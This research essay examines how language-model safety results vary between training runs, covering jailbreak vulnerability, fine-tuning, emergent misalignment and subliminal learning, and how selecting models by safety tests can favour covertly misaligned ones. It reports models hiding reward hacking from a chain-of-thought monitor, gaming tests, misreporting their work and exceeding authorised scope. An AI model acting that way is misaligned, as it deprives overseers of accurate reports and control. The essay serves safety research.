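### Which jailbreaks work on a second run

Chang and colleagues took three pretraining runs of each of 25 recipes that differed only in their pretraining text, and post-trained every base model with two seeds, which gave them 150 models. The post-training followed Tülu 3, a public recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to prefer the better of two answers.

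Chang and colleagues gave every model 3,212 prompts, each a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak, and collected 20 answers to each prompt. Another model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals. To find out whether two models fail on the same prompts, they correlated the models' vulnerabilities across all the prompts.

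Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. To correct for this, they measured how well each model agreed with itself across two halves of its answers, which gives its reliability $\rho$, and divided the measured correlation $r$ between models $a$ and $b$ accordingly:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

In one set of twelve models, for example, two post-trainings of the same base model had a measured correlation of 0.930. With reliabilities of about 0.945, the corrected value is 0.984. The averages over all 25 recipes were:

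| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Recipe and base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| Recipe only, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining text nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the pretraining text lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in this order in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's pretraining run affects which jailbreaks work on it much more than its data does.

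Older work on BERT found the opposite, that a new fine-tuning seed changed more individual predictions than a new pretraining seed did. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a last layer with random weights, whereas Tülu 3 post-training adds no new weights.

All three correlations are high, so much of the pattern is common to every model in the study. Most of them refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues could separate this common part on 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 jailbreak templates with 300 requests. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both to isolate how a model responds to a particular combination of template and request. After the subtraction, the gap in correlation between model pairs that share a base model and model pairs that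 share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. A template's general strength therefore carries over to new runs much better than its success with a particular request.

The small effect of the data may also reflect how similar the recipes were. Their pretraining texts came from five source collections, and every recipe used the same architecture and post-training. Very different text might have a larger effect.

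The gap between runs barely changed when Chang and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's safety data with other public data for one recipe (0.178, compared with 0.175 before), so it does not depend on one set of safety examples. It also appeared in smaller models trained on that recipe's text, at 0.204 for 150 million weights and 0.211 for 300 million, compared with 0.171 for one billion. Three sizes are too few to show whether the gap shrinks in larger models, and repeating this design at a larger scale would take a lot of compute. Madaan and colleagues did ten runs with 7 billion weights, and each took about 15,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

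### Repeating the seed does not repeat the model

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed itself determines which prompts a model fails on. They pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed and post-trained each copy with four seeds.

Models from these same-seed reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between separate post-training runs of the same base model. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two averages. The correlation between the two reruns was only 0.851, even though they used the same hardware and software.

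Even that small gain may not come from the seed. On harmless prompts, models with the same seed agreed less than models with different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851. The published intervals account for variation between prompts but not between pretraining runs, and only three runs used the repeated seed.

The same limitation affects two further runs that separated the seed's effect on initial weights from its effect on data order. One combined the initial weights of base model 1 with the data order of base model 2, and the other did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. The interval for the effect of sharing the initial weights is narrow, from −0.008 to 0.007, but the standard error was 0.051 when Chang and colleagues left out one base model at a time.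 Sharing the initial weights clearly did not make these runs fail more alike, but four base models are too few to rule out an effect of several hundredths.

Post-training repeats much better. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds, changing only how the software divided the work among GPUs. The two versions had a corrected correlation of 0.9999, and their refusal rates differed by at most 2.23 points on any of seven prompt sources. The weights still differed slightly, by about a quarter as much as with a new post-training seed. These results fit Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are far more stable than new ones. Someone who has kept the base model can therefore nearly recreate a lost post-trained model, at least with this recipe, but a lost base model is much harder to recreate.

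### How the judge affects these results

WildGuard often misclassifies refusals as compliance. Two of the study's authors labelled 400 answers from the 150 models by hand. In a weighted estimate based on 383 of those answers, they classified 29.7% as compliant, while WildGuard classified 54.9% as compliant. WildGuard missed few compliant answers, but only about half of those it flagged as compliant were. Correcting for these errors lowers the average vulnerability of the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

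Two models post-trained from the same base model often give nearly the same answer. If WildGuard mislabels both answers in the same way, the shared error inflates the correlation between the models. The two authors therefore labelled another 1,200 answers, from four models on 100 prompts, without knowing which model had written them or how WildGuard had labelled them. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between models that shared a base model than between models from different runs (interval 0.036 to 0.294). With WildGuard's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203.

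These labels are decent evidence that the gap is real, but they leave its size uncertain. WildGuard could be inflating the gap by as much as 0.157, the upper end of the interval for the difference between the two estimates. The labelling was also hard, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.65 between the two authors on what counts as a refusal.

### Fine-tuning a finished model

Many developers fine-tune a released model for their own task instead of pretraining one. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently this happens. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two general instruction datasets, with five seeds per combination, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score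 was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, five Llama models fine-tuned for four passes through the Dolly dataset had scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Someone who fine-tuned only one model could have obtained either value.

Sampling explains part of that range, because the models wrote these answers at temperature 0.7. With 440 requests, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so results from five identical models would typically span up to 4.6 points. The 9-point range is also the widest the team found, so it overstates the usual difference between seeds.

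The increase in harmfulness is much more reliable than its exact size. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds, and harmfulness was far lower than after training on the human-written answers. They concluded that the new content causes most of the damage, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Smaller effects are easier to misjudge. For Llama, a higher sampling temperature raised average harmfulness, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a single fine-tuned model could have shown the opposite effect.

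Two models that refuse equally often can also differ after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained billion-parameter model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens of text. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the six models scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. All six then went through the same DPO, which did not target safety, and refused less often afterwards.

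Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the model trained last on ordinary web pages, and by 24.0 points in the model trained last on text containing harmful scenarios and safety critiques. Over three seeds, the difference averaged 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9, giving a 95% interval of roughly 6.0 to 10.4. Most of the protection disappeared when safety text came first and web text last.

This experiment shows that two models with equal refusal scores can differ in ways that appear only after further training. The developers changed the data and not the seed, so the experiment does not measure variation between runs. Equal refusal scores might also hide chance differences between pretraining runs, but nobody has tested this with repeated runs.

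The three runs with different seeds also repeated only the later stages, starting from a single pretraining run. Lu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a second model family, Pythia, where the losses were 25.3 and 10.5 points. But the effect shrank when the 500 million tokens were a smaller share of training. For a copy made after 504 billion tokens instead of 49 billion, the difference was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5, too small to distinguish from zero with three seeds. After about 4 trillion tokens, it was 0.5 points. Current large models train on at least that much text, so such a short final stage may matter little for them.

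### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and on a narrow task it can also cause broad misbehaviour, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on insecure code could give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They have also described "weird generalization", in which a model trained on a narrow behaviour develops a broader one.

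An average could hide two groups of runs here, as with Sahu and Pandey's web agents. An average rate of 30% harmful answers may come from a moderate problem in every model or a severe one in a few.

Recent studies give little information about which case is more common. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used three seeds but reports only their mean. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Some of those differences could be specific to the individual run rather than the dataset, as many jailbreak failures are, and only repeating the same fine-tuning could show which.

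*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately made misaligned. The researchers excluded runs in which the first fine-tuning failed to cause misalignment. This was reasonable because they were studying how later training affects a misaligned model, but an estimate of how often the first fine-tuning causes misalignment would need to include the failed runs.

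Cost is one reason for the lack of repeated runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studies training on alignment documents before the final fine-tuning. Most of its results come from a single model because testing a model many times costs less than retraining it. The researchers did repeat the final fine-tuning for one setup, starting each time from the same earlier models.

The closest thing to a repeated-run test comes from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the learning rate changed during training. They wanted to find a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. A few runs seemed to do so, but their advantage shrank as the amount of test data grew, as it would if it came from measurement noise. This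 suggests that the *average* level of misalignment depends mostly on how well the model has learned the training data. However, the experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and it varied the learning rate rather than the seed.

Running more seeds would not catch every error. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights and then trained it on safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return after a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the team matched their lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. Repeating the original experiment with 20 seeds would probably have given the same misleading result each time, because every run would have used the same flawed data.

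### Do traits pass only between related models?

Another kind of experiment tests how much two pretraining runs have in common internally. In *subliminal learning*, one model (the teacher) has a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and generates data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. A second model (the student) trains on this data and acquires the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who first described the effect, found no transfer between models with independent initialisations and offered a mathematical explanation.

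A simplified version assumes that both models start from the same weights and that the teacher's training changes them by a small amount $\delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the starting model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J\delta$. A student that learns to copy them by minimising squared error takes a first step in the direction $J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

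$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so copying the teacher's outputs on *any* subject tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, and the student can acquire the trait as a result. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different $J$ and the guarantee no longer holds. Transfer might still happen in that case, but this argument does not predict it.

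Some later work supports the stronger view that transfer requires a shared initialisation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two networks must start out very similar to develop the internal structures that carry the signal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was good at counting letters, and students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model as the teacher got better at counting letters, but a student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student's 9.3%.

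Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur without a shared initialisation, though it is usually much weaker. They used the 160-million-weight PolyPythias runs, some of which share initial weights but not data order, and added two models that share only data order. Teachers preferred a certain animal, and students learned from numbers the teachers generated. The next table gives the share of students that were more likely than any control student to name the animal, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

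| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last row, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance alone would produce more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. The students came from a search over many training settings, so the percentages do not predict how often transfer would happen in ordinary use. The results are strong evidence that transfer can happen between separately initialised models. In a few cases the effect was large, with a maximum increase of 61.1 points.

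In these Pythia models, a shared initialisation helped much more than a shared data order. In the DataDecide models, which Chang and colleagues also used, a shared initialisation had no special advantage. Pairs that shared only their initial weights had a median increase of 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for pairs that shared only their pretraining text and 9.6 for pairs that shared the whole trained model. In both families, sharing the trained model had by far the largest effect, as it did for jailbreaks.

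Subliminal learning also repeats fairly well when only the fine-tuning seed changes. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained students with five seeds each and confirmed the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B. But all five seeds used the same 10,000 examples from the teacher, so the spread between them doesn't include variation from collecting new examples.

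The choice of model and trait made a large difference. Qwen students whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for control students. Qwen students whose teachers liked elephants, dogs or tigers became *less* likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. Five seeds on one model and one animal could therefore give a consistent result that does not hold for another model or animal.

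### Average rates and particular failures

Average rates of refusal or harmful behaviour repeat roughly from run to run. In Chang and colleagues' study, the recipe accounted for about half of the variance (interval 12% to 70%) in how often jailbreaks worked on a model. On WildGuard's scale, a single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, while the recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Two runs of one recipe can therefore differ as much as two recipes do.

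This makes single models a poor basis for ranking recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. That is about what the variances predict. If a share $q$ of the variance comes from the recipes and all the scores follow bell curves, the chance of getting the order wrong is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{q}$$

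With $q$ at about one half, this gives 25%. Training three base models per recipe and post-training each once would raise $q$ to about 0.76, but the recipes would still be ranked in the wrong order about 16% of the time. Most of those mistakes would involve recipes with similar averages, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

The post-training seed can also change how often a model refuses overall without much affecting which prompts it is most likely to refuse. In a check on another base model, OLMo 2 1B, Chang and colleagues changed only the seed of the DPO stage. Refusal rates differed by 2.8 to 7.6 points among three seeds, depending on the source of the prompts, but the corrected correlations between the models stayed between 0.981 and 0.989.

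Particular failures carry over to another pretraining run much less reliably:

| Finding on one model | New post-training seed | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that works at least nine times in ten does so again | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| The best of 91 jailbreak templates is still the best | 67% | 27% |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another is reversed | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| A lead of more than 20 points is reversed | 0.05% | 8.9% |

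Sampling noise explains some of the changes in the first two rows. A prompt that works 18 times out of 20 may work only 17 times in the next 20, and the best template may lead the runner-up by very little. This noise affects both columns, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either figure alone. In the last two rows, even clear differences between templates often disappear in a new pretraining run.

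A large set of successful prompts loses much less of its effectiveness. Chang and colleagues used half of one model's answers to choose the 10% of prompts that worked best on it, and the other half to measure how often those prompts worked. On a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe, the prompts worked only about 7% less often. Many individual prompts worked better or worse on the second model, but these changes mostly cancelled out.

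The prompts a model fails on are distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and tried to match it with the model from the same run that had the other post-training seed. They succeeded all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. They also tried to identify the recipe of runs that were not among the references, and were right for 24 of 50 models (48%), compared with the 4% expected from guessing. Which prompts fail is therefore also related to the recipe, but much less strongly than to the run.

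## Choosing a model for release by its safety test results

Runs of the same training recipe can fail in different ways, so a developer whose model does badly on a safety test could discard it and train new ones until one passes. This is the kind of selection described earlier, but a safety test is often only a proxy for what the developer wants, whereas an accuracy test samples it directly. The developer wants an *aligned* model, one that does what its developers and users intend even when nobody is checking, but can only observe what the model does on the test. A model selected this way can therefore keep its good score on new test items and still be misaligned.

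### Picking with a test and training against it

The developer could also reward the model during training for passing the test, which many researchers consider dangerous. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned ones that are harder to detect. It also describes an experiment at OpenAI in which Baker and colleagues trained a language model on coding tasks. A monitor checked the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs of cheating, such as making the tests pass without writing code that works. After training against this monitor, the model still cheated but no longer made it obvious in its reasoning.

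Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that picking a model by its test results does not have this problem. He was answering the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only pause or train against the detector. In his example, the developer has a list of training ideas, and 90% of the models they produce are misaligned. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights would turn any misaligned model that fails into one that passes.

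If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, training can make that small change. MacDermott expects that misaligned models would then learn to pass the test while staying misaligned, so a model that passes would have only a 10% chance of being aligned. He grants that this is a judgement about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

The other procedure leaves the test until training is over. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too, so half of the passing models are aligned. Write $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test". Bayes' rule then gives the odds as

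$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} = 9 \times \frac{1}{9} = 1$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs $1/0.18$, or about 5.6, runs on average to get one that passes.

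MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test, and the first person to see it gets the translation from ChatGPT. Alice's test works because the people she asks haven't changed in response to it.

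He concedes that picking a model this way helps little when few models are aligned and the test is weak. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models pass just twice as often as misaligned ones, the odds are $2 \times 1/99$, and a model that passes has about a 2% probability of being aligned. Several tests together can do much better than one if their errors are independent. In the main example, using two such tests would raise the probability to 90% and take 11 runs on average.

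That calculation assumes that the test's error rate is right for whatever misaligned models the developer actually trains, that each run is an independent draw, and that the developer takes the first model to pass. Each of the next three cases drops one of these assumptions, using illustrative numbers that are not MacDermott's.

### Models that behave well only when tested

A misaligned model might detect a test and behave well during it. Suppose that 10% of models are aligned, 60% are openly misaligned, and 30% are covertly misaligned and pass as often as aligned models do.

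| Type of model | Out of 100 trained | Number that pass | Share of passing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 9 | 21% |
| Openly misaligned | 60 | 6 | 14% |
| Covertly misaligned | 30 | 27 | 64% |

Picking still roughly doubles the chance of getting an aligned model, from 10% to 21%, but it also roughly doubles the chance of getting a covertly misaligned one, from 30% to 64%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a covertly misaligned model is than an openly misaligned one. If the developer would quickly notice and withdraw an openly misaligned model once it was in use, releasing the first model without a test might do less harm than releasing one that passed.

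The developer would see no sign of this. A model passes after 2.4 runs on average instead of 5.6, which looks like good news about the recipe. The developer also has to estimate the test's error rate from models already known to be misaligned, such as model organisms. If those all misbehave openly, the developer will find that 10% of misaligned models pass and will put the chance that a passing model is aligned at 50%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. Even a series of tests that removed every openly misaligned model would leave three covert models for each aligned one, so that chance could never exceed 25%.

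MacDermott's comparison between picking a model by its test results and training against the test is more reliable than his number. Training against the test could turn the 60 openly misaligned models into covertly misaligned ones, and then only 10% of the models that pass would be aligned. Picking doesn't change how many models are aligned, openly misaligned or covertly misaligned.

### When all seeds share the recipe's fault

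MacDermott's developer tries a new training idea each time. Someone who keeps the recipe and changes only the seed is in a different position, because the fault may lie in the recipe. In the extreme case, all runs of a recipe share one fate, so either every seed produces an aligned model or none does. Suppose 10% of recipes are of the good kind and the test is as accurate as before. If the first run passes, the chance that the model is aligned is 50%. If the first run fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out:

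$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

These odds correspond to a probability of 10%. After two failures and a pass, the odds are 1 to 81, or 1.2%.

Reality probably lies between this extreme and independent runs. The middle column of the next table shows one possibility, in which half of all recipes never produce an aligned model and the other half produce one in 20% of runs, so the average is again 10%.

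| Failures before the first pass | Runs independent | Half of recipes can succeed | All runs share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% | practically 0 |

In the last column, a developer who keeps retrying will eventually get a pass from any recipe, since a misaligned model passes one time in ten. Of all the models released this way, 10% would be aligned. MacDermott expects the same figure from training against the test, so picking a model by its test results has no advantage over that when the fault is shared and retries are unlimited.

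The number of failed runs is therefore part of the evidence about the model that passed. The number of candidates did not affect the confirmation score for the hospital's letter sorter, because the new letters directly tested the property the hospital cared about. But a safety test measures alignment only indirectly, so what we know about the recipe still matters, and each failed run is evidence against it.

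Which column applies depends on whether the developer repeats post-training or pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, two post-trainings of the same base model failed on almost the same prompts, while separate pretraining runs differed much more. So for jailbreaks, the last column roughly fits models that differ only in their post-training seed, and it fits separately pretrained models less well. Nobody has measured which column fits deception or other kinds of misalignment in large models.

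Changing the recipe after a failure or two is safer than changing the seed, but new recipes may share faults too. One objection to MacDermott's argument is that ideas for alignment are correlated, since many of them work if alignment is easy and almost none do if it is hard. The reply was that picking among ideas does help only when some work and others don't, but that probably not all of them would work even if alignment is easy. A second critic argues that every failure should lower a developer's confidence in the ideas not yet tried, because the same community thinks up all the ideas and the models learn from the same internet.

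### Taking the top scorer

A developer might train a fixed number of models and release the one with the best safety score, rather than stopping at the first to pass. This can be a good rule, although picking the highest score always inflates the result. If the scores of aligned and misaligned models followed bell curves of equal width, and aligned models had the higher average, a higher score would always be stronger evidence of alignment.

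Choosing the model with the highest safety score fails if some misaligned models score higher than any aligned model can. An aligned model will sometimes misunderstand a request or admit a mistake. If a test penalizes admitted mistakes, only a model that never admits any can get a perfect score.

Suppose that 10% of models are aligned, 88% are misaligned in ordinary ways, and 2% are misaligned but game the test perfectly. Assume also, in the rule's favor, that aligned models always score above the ordinary misaligned ones. The top scorer of $n$ runs is then aligned if the runs produce at least one aligned model and none that games the test, which has probability $0.98^n - 0.88^n$.

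| Runs | Top scorer is aligned | Top scorer is a perfect faker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 38% | 10% |
| 10 | 54% | 18% |
| 20 | 59% | 33% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |

Some searching helps a lot because it makes it likely that at least one candidate is aligned. Beyond about 20 runs, more searching mostly finds fakers. The developer cannot tell where this shift happens without knowing how many fakers the recipe produces.

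A developer can avoid the problem by stopping the search at the first model that passes. If all fakers pass and the test otherwise works as in MacDermott's example, that model has a 45% chance of being aligned and a 10% chance of being a faker, however long the search takes. A developer who already has several passing models would do better to choose among them on other grounds than to treat a safety test score of 99.5% as better than 98%.

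### Learning from the failures

Few developers would discard a failed model without finding out why it failed. They look at the transcripts, change the data or the reward, and train again. MacDermott acknowledges this, noting that people who validate ordinary models use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and usually want the highest score, not just a pass. He accepts that this can fit the models to the test, but argues that in practice it is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

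How small depends on what the developers change. If they remove the cause of the misbehaviour, more of their models will be aligned. If they remove only the symptoms that the test detects, the share of aligned models stays at 10%, but more of the misaligned ones pass. If 30% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 25%. If misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, that chance falls to 10%, the same as before testing. The pass rate rises in both cases, so the developers can't use it to tell whether they have removed the cause or only the symptoms.

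A second test that plays no part in these repairs can distinguish the two. It has to differ in kind from the first, because new questions of the same type would probably miss the same symptoms. Like any confirmation set, it becomes less reliable with reuse. It can also become less reliable without reuse, because published descriptions of it may end up in the next model's pretraining data, and that model may then recognise the test.

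### When training on the test may be better

One published reply to MacDermott rejects the rule that developers should always hold the test back from training. Using the same odds formula, it argues that training on a test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, because more misaligned models learn to pass, but may also raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the product of the two.

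In MacDermott's example, the product is 1, so a model that passes has a 50% probability of being aligned. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models to 30% and reduced the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3, the odds would be $3 \times 0.3/0.7$, which gives a probability of 56%. With a share of 20% and the same ratio, the probability would be 43%. If training made the test completely uninformative, it would have to raise the share of aligned models above 50% to be worthwhile.

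The reply gives reasons why this might happen. A model's values may be easier to shape early in training than later. A half-trained model may also be too weak to fool a test that it could easily fool once it was more capable. A developer could use the test early, when passing still requires good behaviour, and then try to preserve that behaviour as the model improves. Whether training works like this is an empirical question, and the reply offers a thought experiment rather than data.

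Picking can also be expensive, since it takes 5.6 runs on average in MacDermott's example. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion, and a company might discard a few before giving up on the approach. If a company can afford only one run, its model will fail the test 82% of the time, and the company then has to choose between releasing nothing and releasing a model with about a 1% chance of being aligned. Testing early would reduce the average cost of picking to about 1.5 full runs if a test after a tenth of training were as informative as one at the end.

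The reply's most practical advice is to use failed runs to find out which training ideas are bad, instead of only training more models from the same recipe. This is the right response to the table of shared fates, where a developer who keeps training models from a bad recipe until one passes the safety tests learns very little from that pass.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some stand-ins for good behavior and keeping others for evaluation, since a stand-in is much more useful for evaluation if nobody has trained on it. Developers cannot avoid training on stand-ins altogether, because ordinary alignment training already rewards models for answers that look good to a human or an AI judge. The essay tentatively concludes that developers should be more willing to train on strong and varied stand-ins. Someone who picks models by test therefore has to get the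 likelihood ratio from the tests kept out of training.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Fairness testing is a simpler version of the problem, because developers can measure what they care about. Equally accurate models can treat groups differently. Two credit models might each predict 80% of repayments correctly, while one approves minority applicants at a rate 8 percentage points below everyone else's and the other at a rate 5 points below. The second is a *less discriminatory alternative*, an idea US employment law has long used. Even if a hiring practice serves a business need, it can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and the employer refuses an alternative that serves the need with less disparity.

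If retraining can produce such alternatives, a company that trains only one model may miss a fairer one. Emily Black, a computer scientist, and several colleagues have argued that companies using predictive models in lending, housing and employment should have a legal duty to search reasonably for fairer models. A lucky seed is useful here, as it was for the hospital's letter sorter, because the company will judge applicants with that one model.

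In separate work, Black and other colleagues warned of *D-hacking*, short for discrimination-hacking. A company that tries many models and picks the one with the smallest measured disparity may have found a model that is fair only on the sample used to test it. The name alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one is statistically significant. D-hacking can happen without any intent to deceive, and a duty to search for less discriminatory models could make it more common.

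Disparity is especially prone to this, because its precision depends on the smallest group. Suppose a lender tests a model on 2,000 past applicants, 200 of whom belong to the minority group. If the model is about 80% accurate and approves about 60% of each group, the standard error of its accuracy is 0.9 points. For the gap between the two approval rates, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1800}} \approx 3.7 \text{ points,}$$

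or about four times as much. As with any shared test, only the part of this error that differs between models affects which one wins.

Suppose the lender trains 20 equally accurate models. Their true gaps average 8 points with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the measurement noise that differs between models has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 4.6 points, but that model's gap among new applicants will be about 7.0. The model is fairer than the average by about 1 point, but the lender would report an improvement of 3.4.

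The duty to search and the warning about D-hacking are compatible if the lender measures the chosen model on a confirmation set. That set needs enough minority applicants, or the measurement will be too noisy to confirm a 1-point improvement. If it also has only 200, the measured gap could easily be 3 points or 11.

If the lender gets this wrong, the mistake will show up in later applications, because anyone with access to the decisions can recalculate the approval rates. The developer of a covertly misaligned model could not find the mistake this way, because repeating the same measurements would give the same result.

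### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October as an update to GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that, in the company's own tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had sometimes given an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

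The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well on a related test. After its agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Yet the next version of Astra failed partly because it exceeded its authorised scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two tests differ in design, so both results may be correct, but a developer who chose a model using one test could get a poor result on the other.

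GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed because of an improvement in another area. Jain said that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. If the same training causes both the persistence and the unauthorised actions, models trained with that recipe from new seeds would tend to fail in the same way, as in the last column of the table of shared fates.

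Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI planned to keep the "base architecture" and run more reinforcement learning on it for future GPT-6 models, so the company does not seem to have started again from scratch. "Base architecture" probably refers to the trained base model, because an architecture is only a design and further reinforcement learning needs a trained network. A successor built on that model would not be an independent draw, because it would inherit whatever the base model contributed to the failure. New data and rewards could also change its behaviour far more than a new seed would.

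OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier update, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems for part of the autumn. That left little time for a new pretraining run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was probably built on an existing base model. Bloomberg did not report whether that base model was also the one behind GPT-6.1.

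According to OpenAI's safety overview, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart, Sol, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was giving inaccurate accounts of its own work. But the overview compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, so their fault may be much milder than the shelved model's. It could also have a different cause, and one recurrence cannot show that the base model was responsible.

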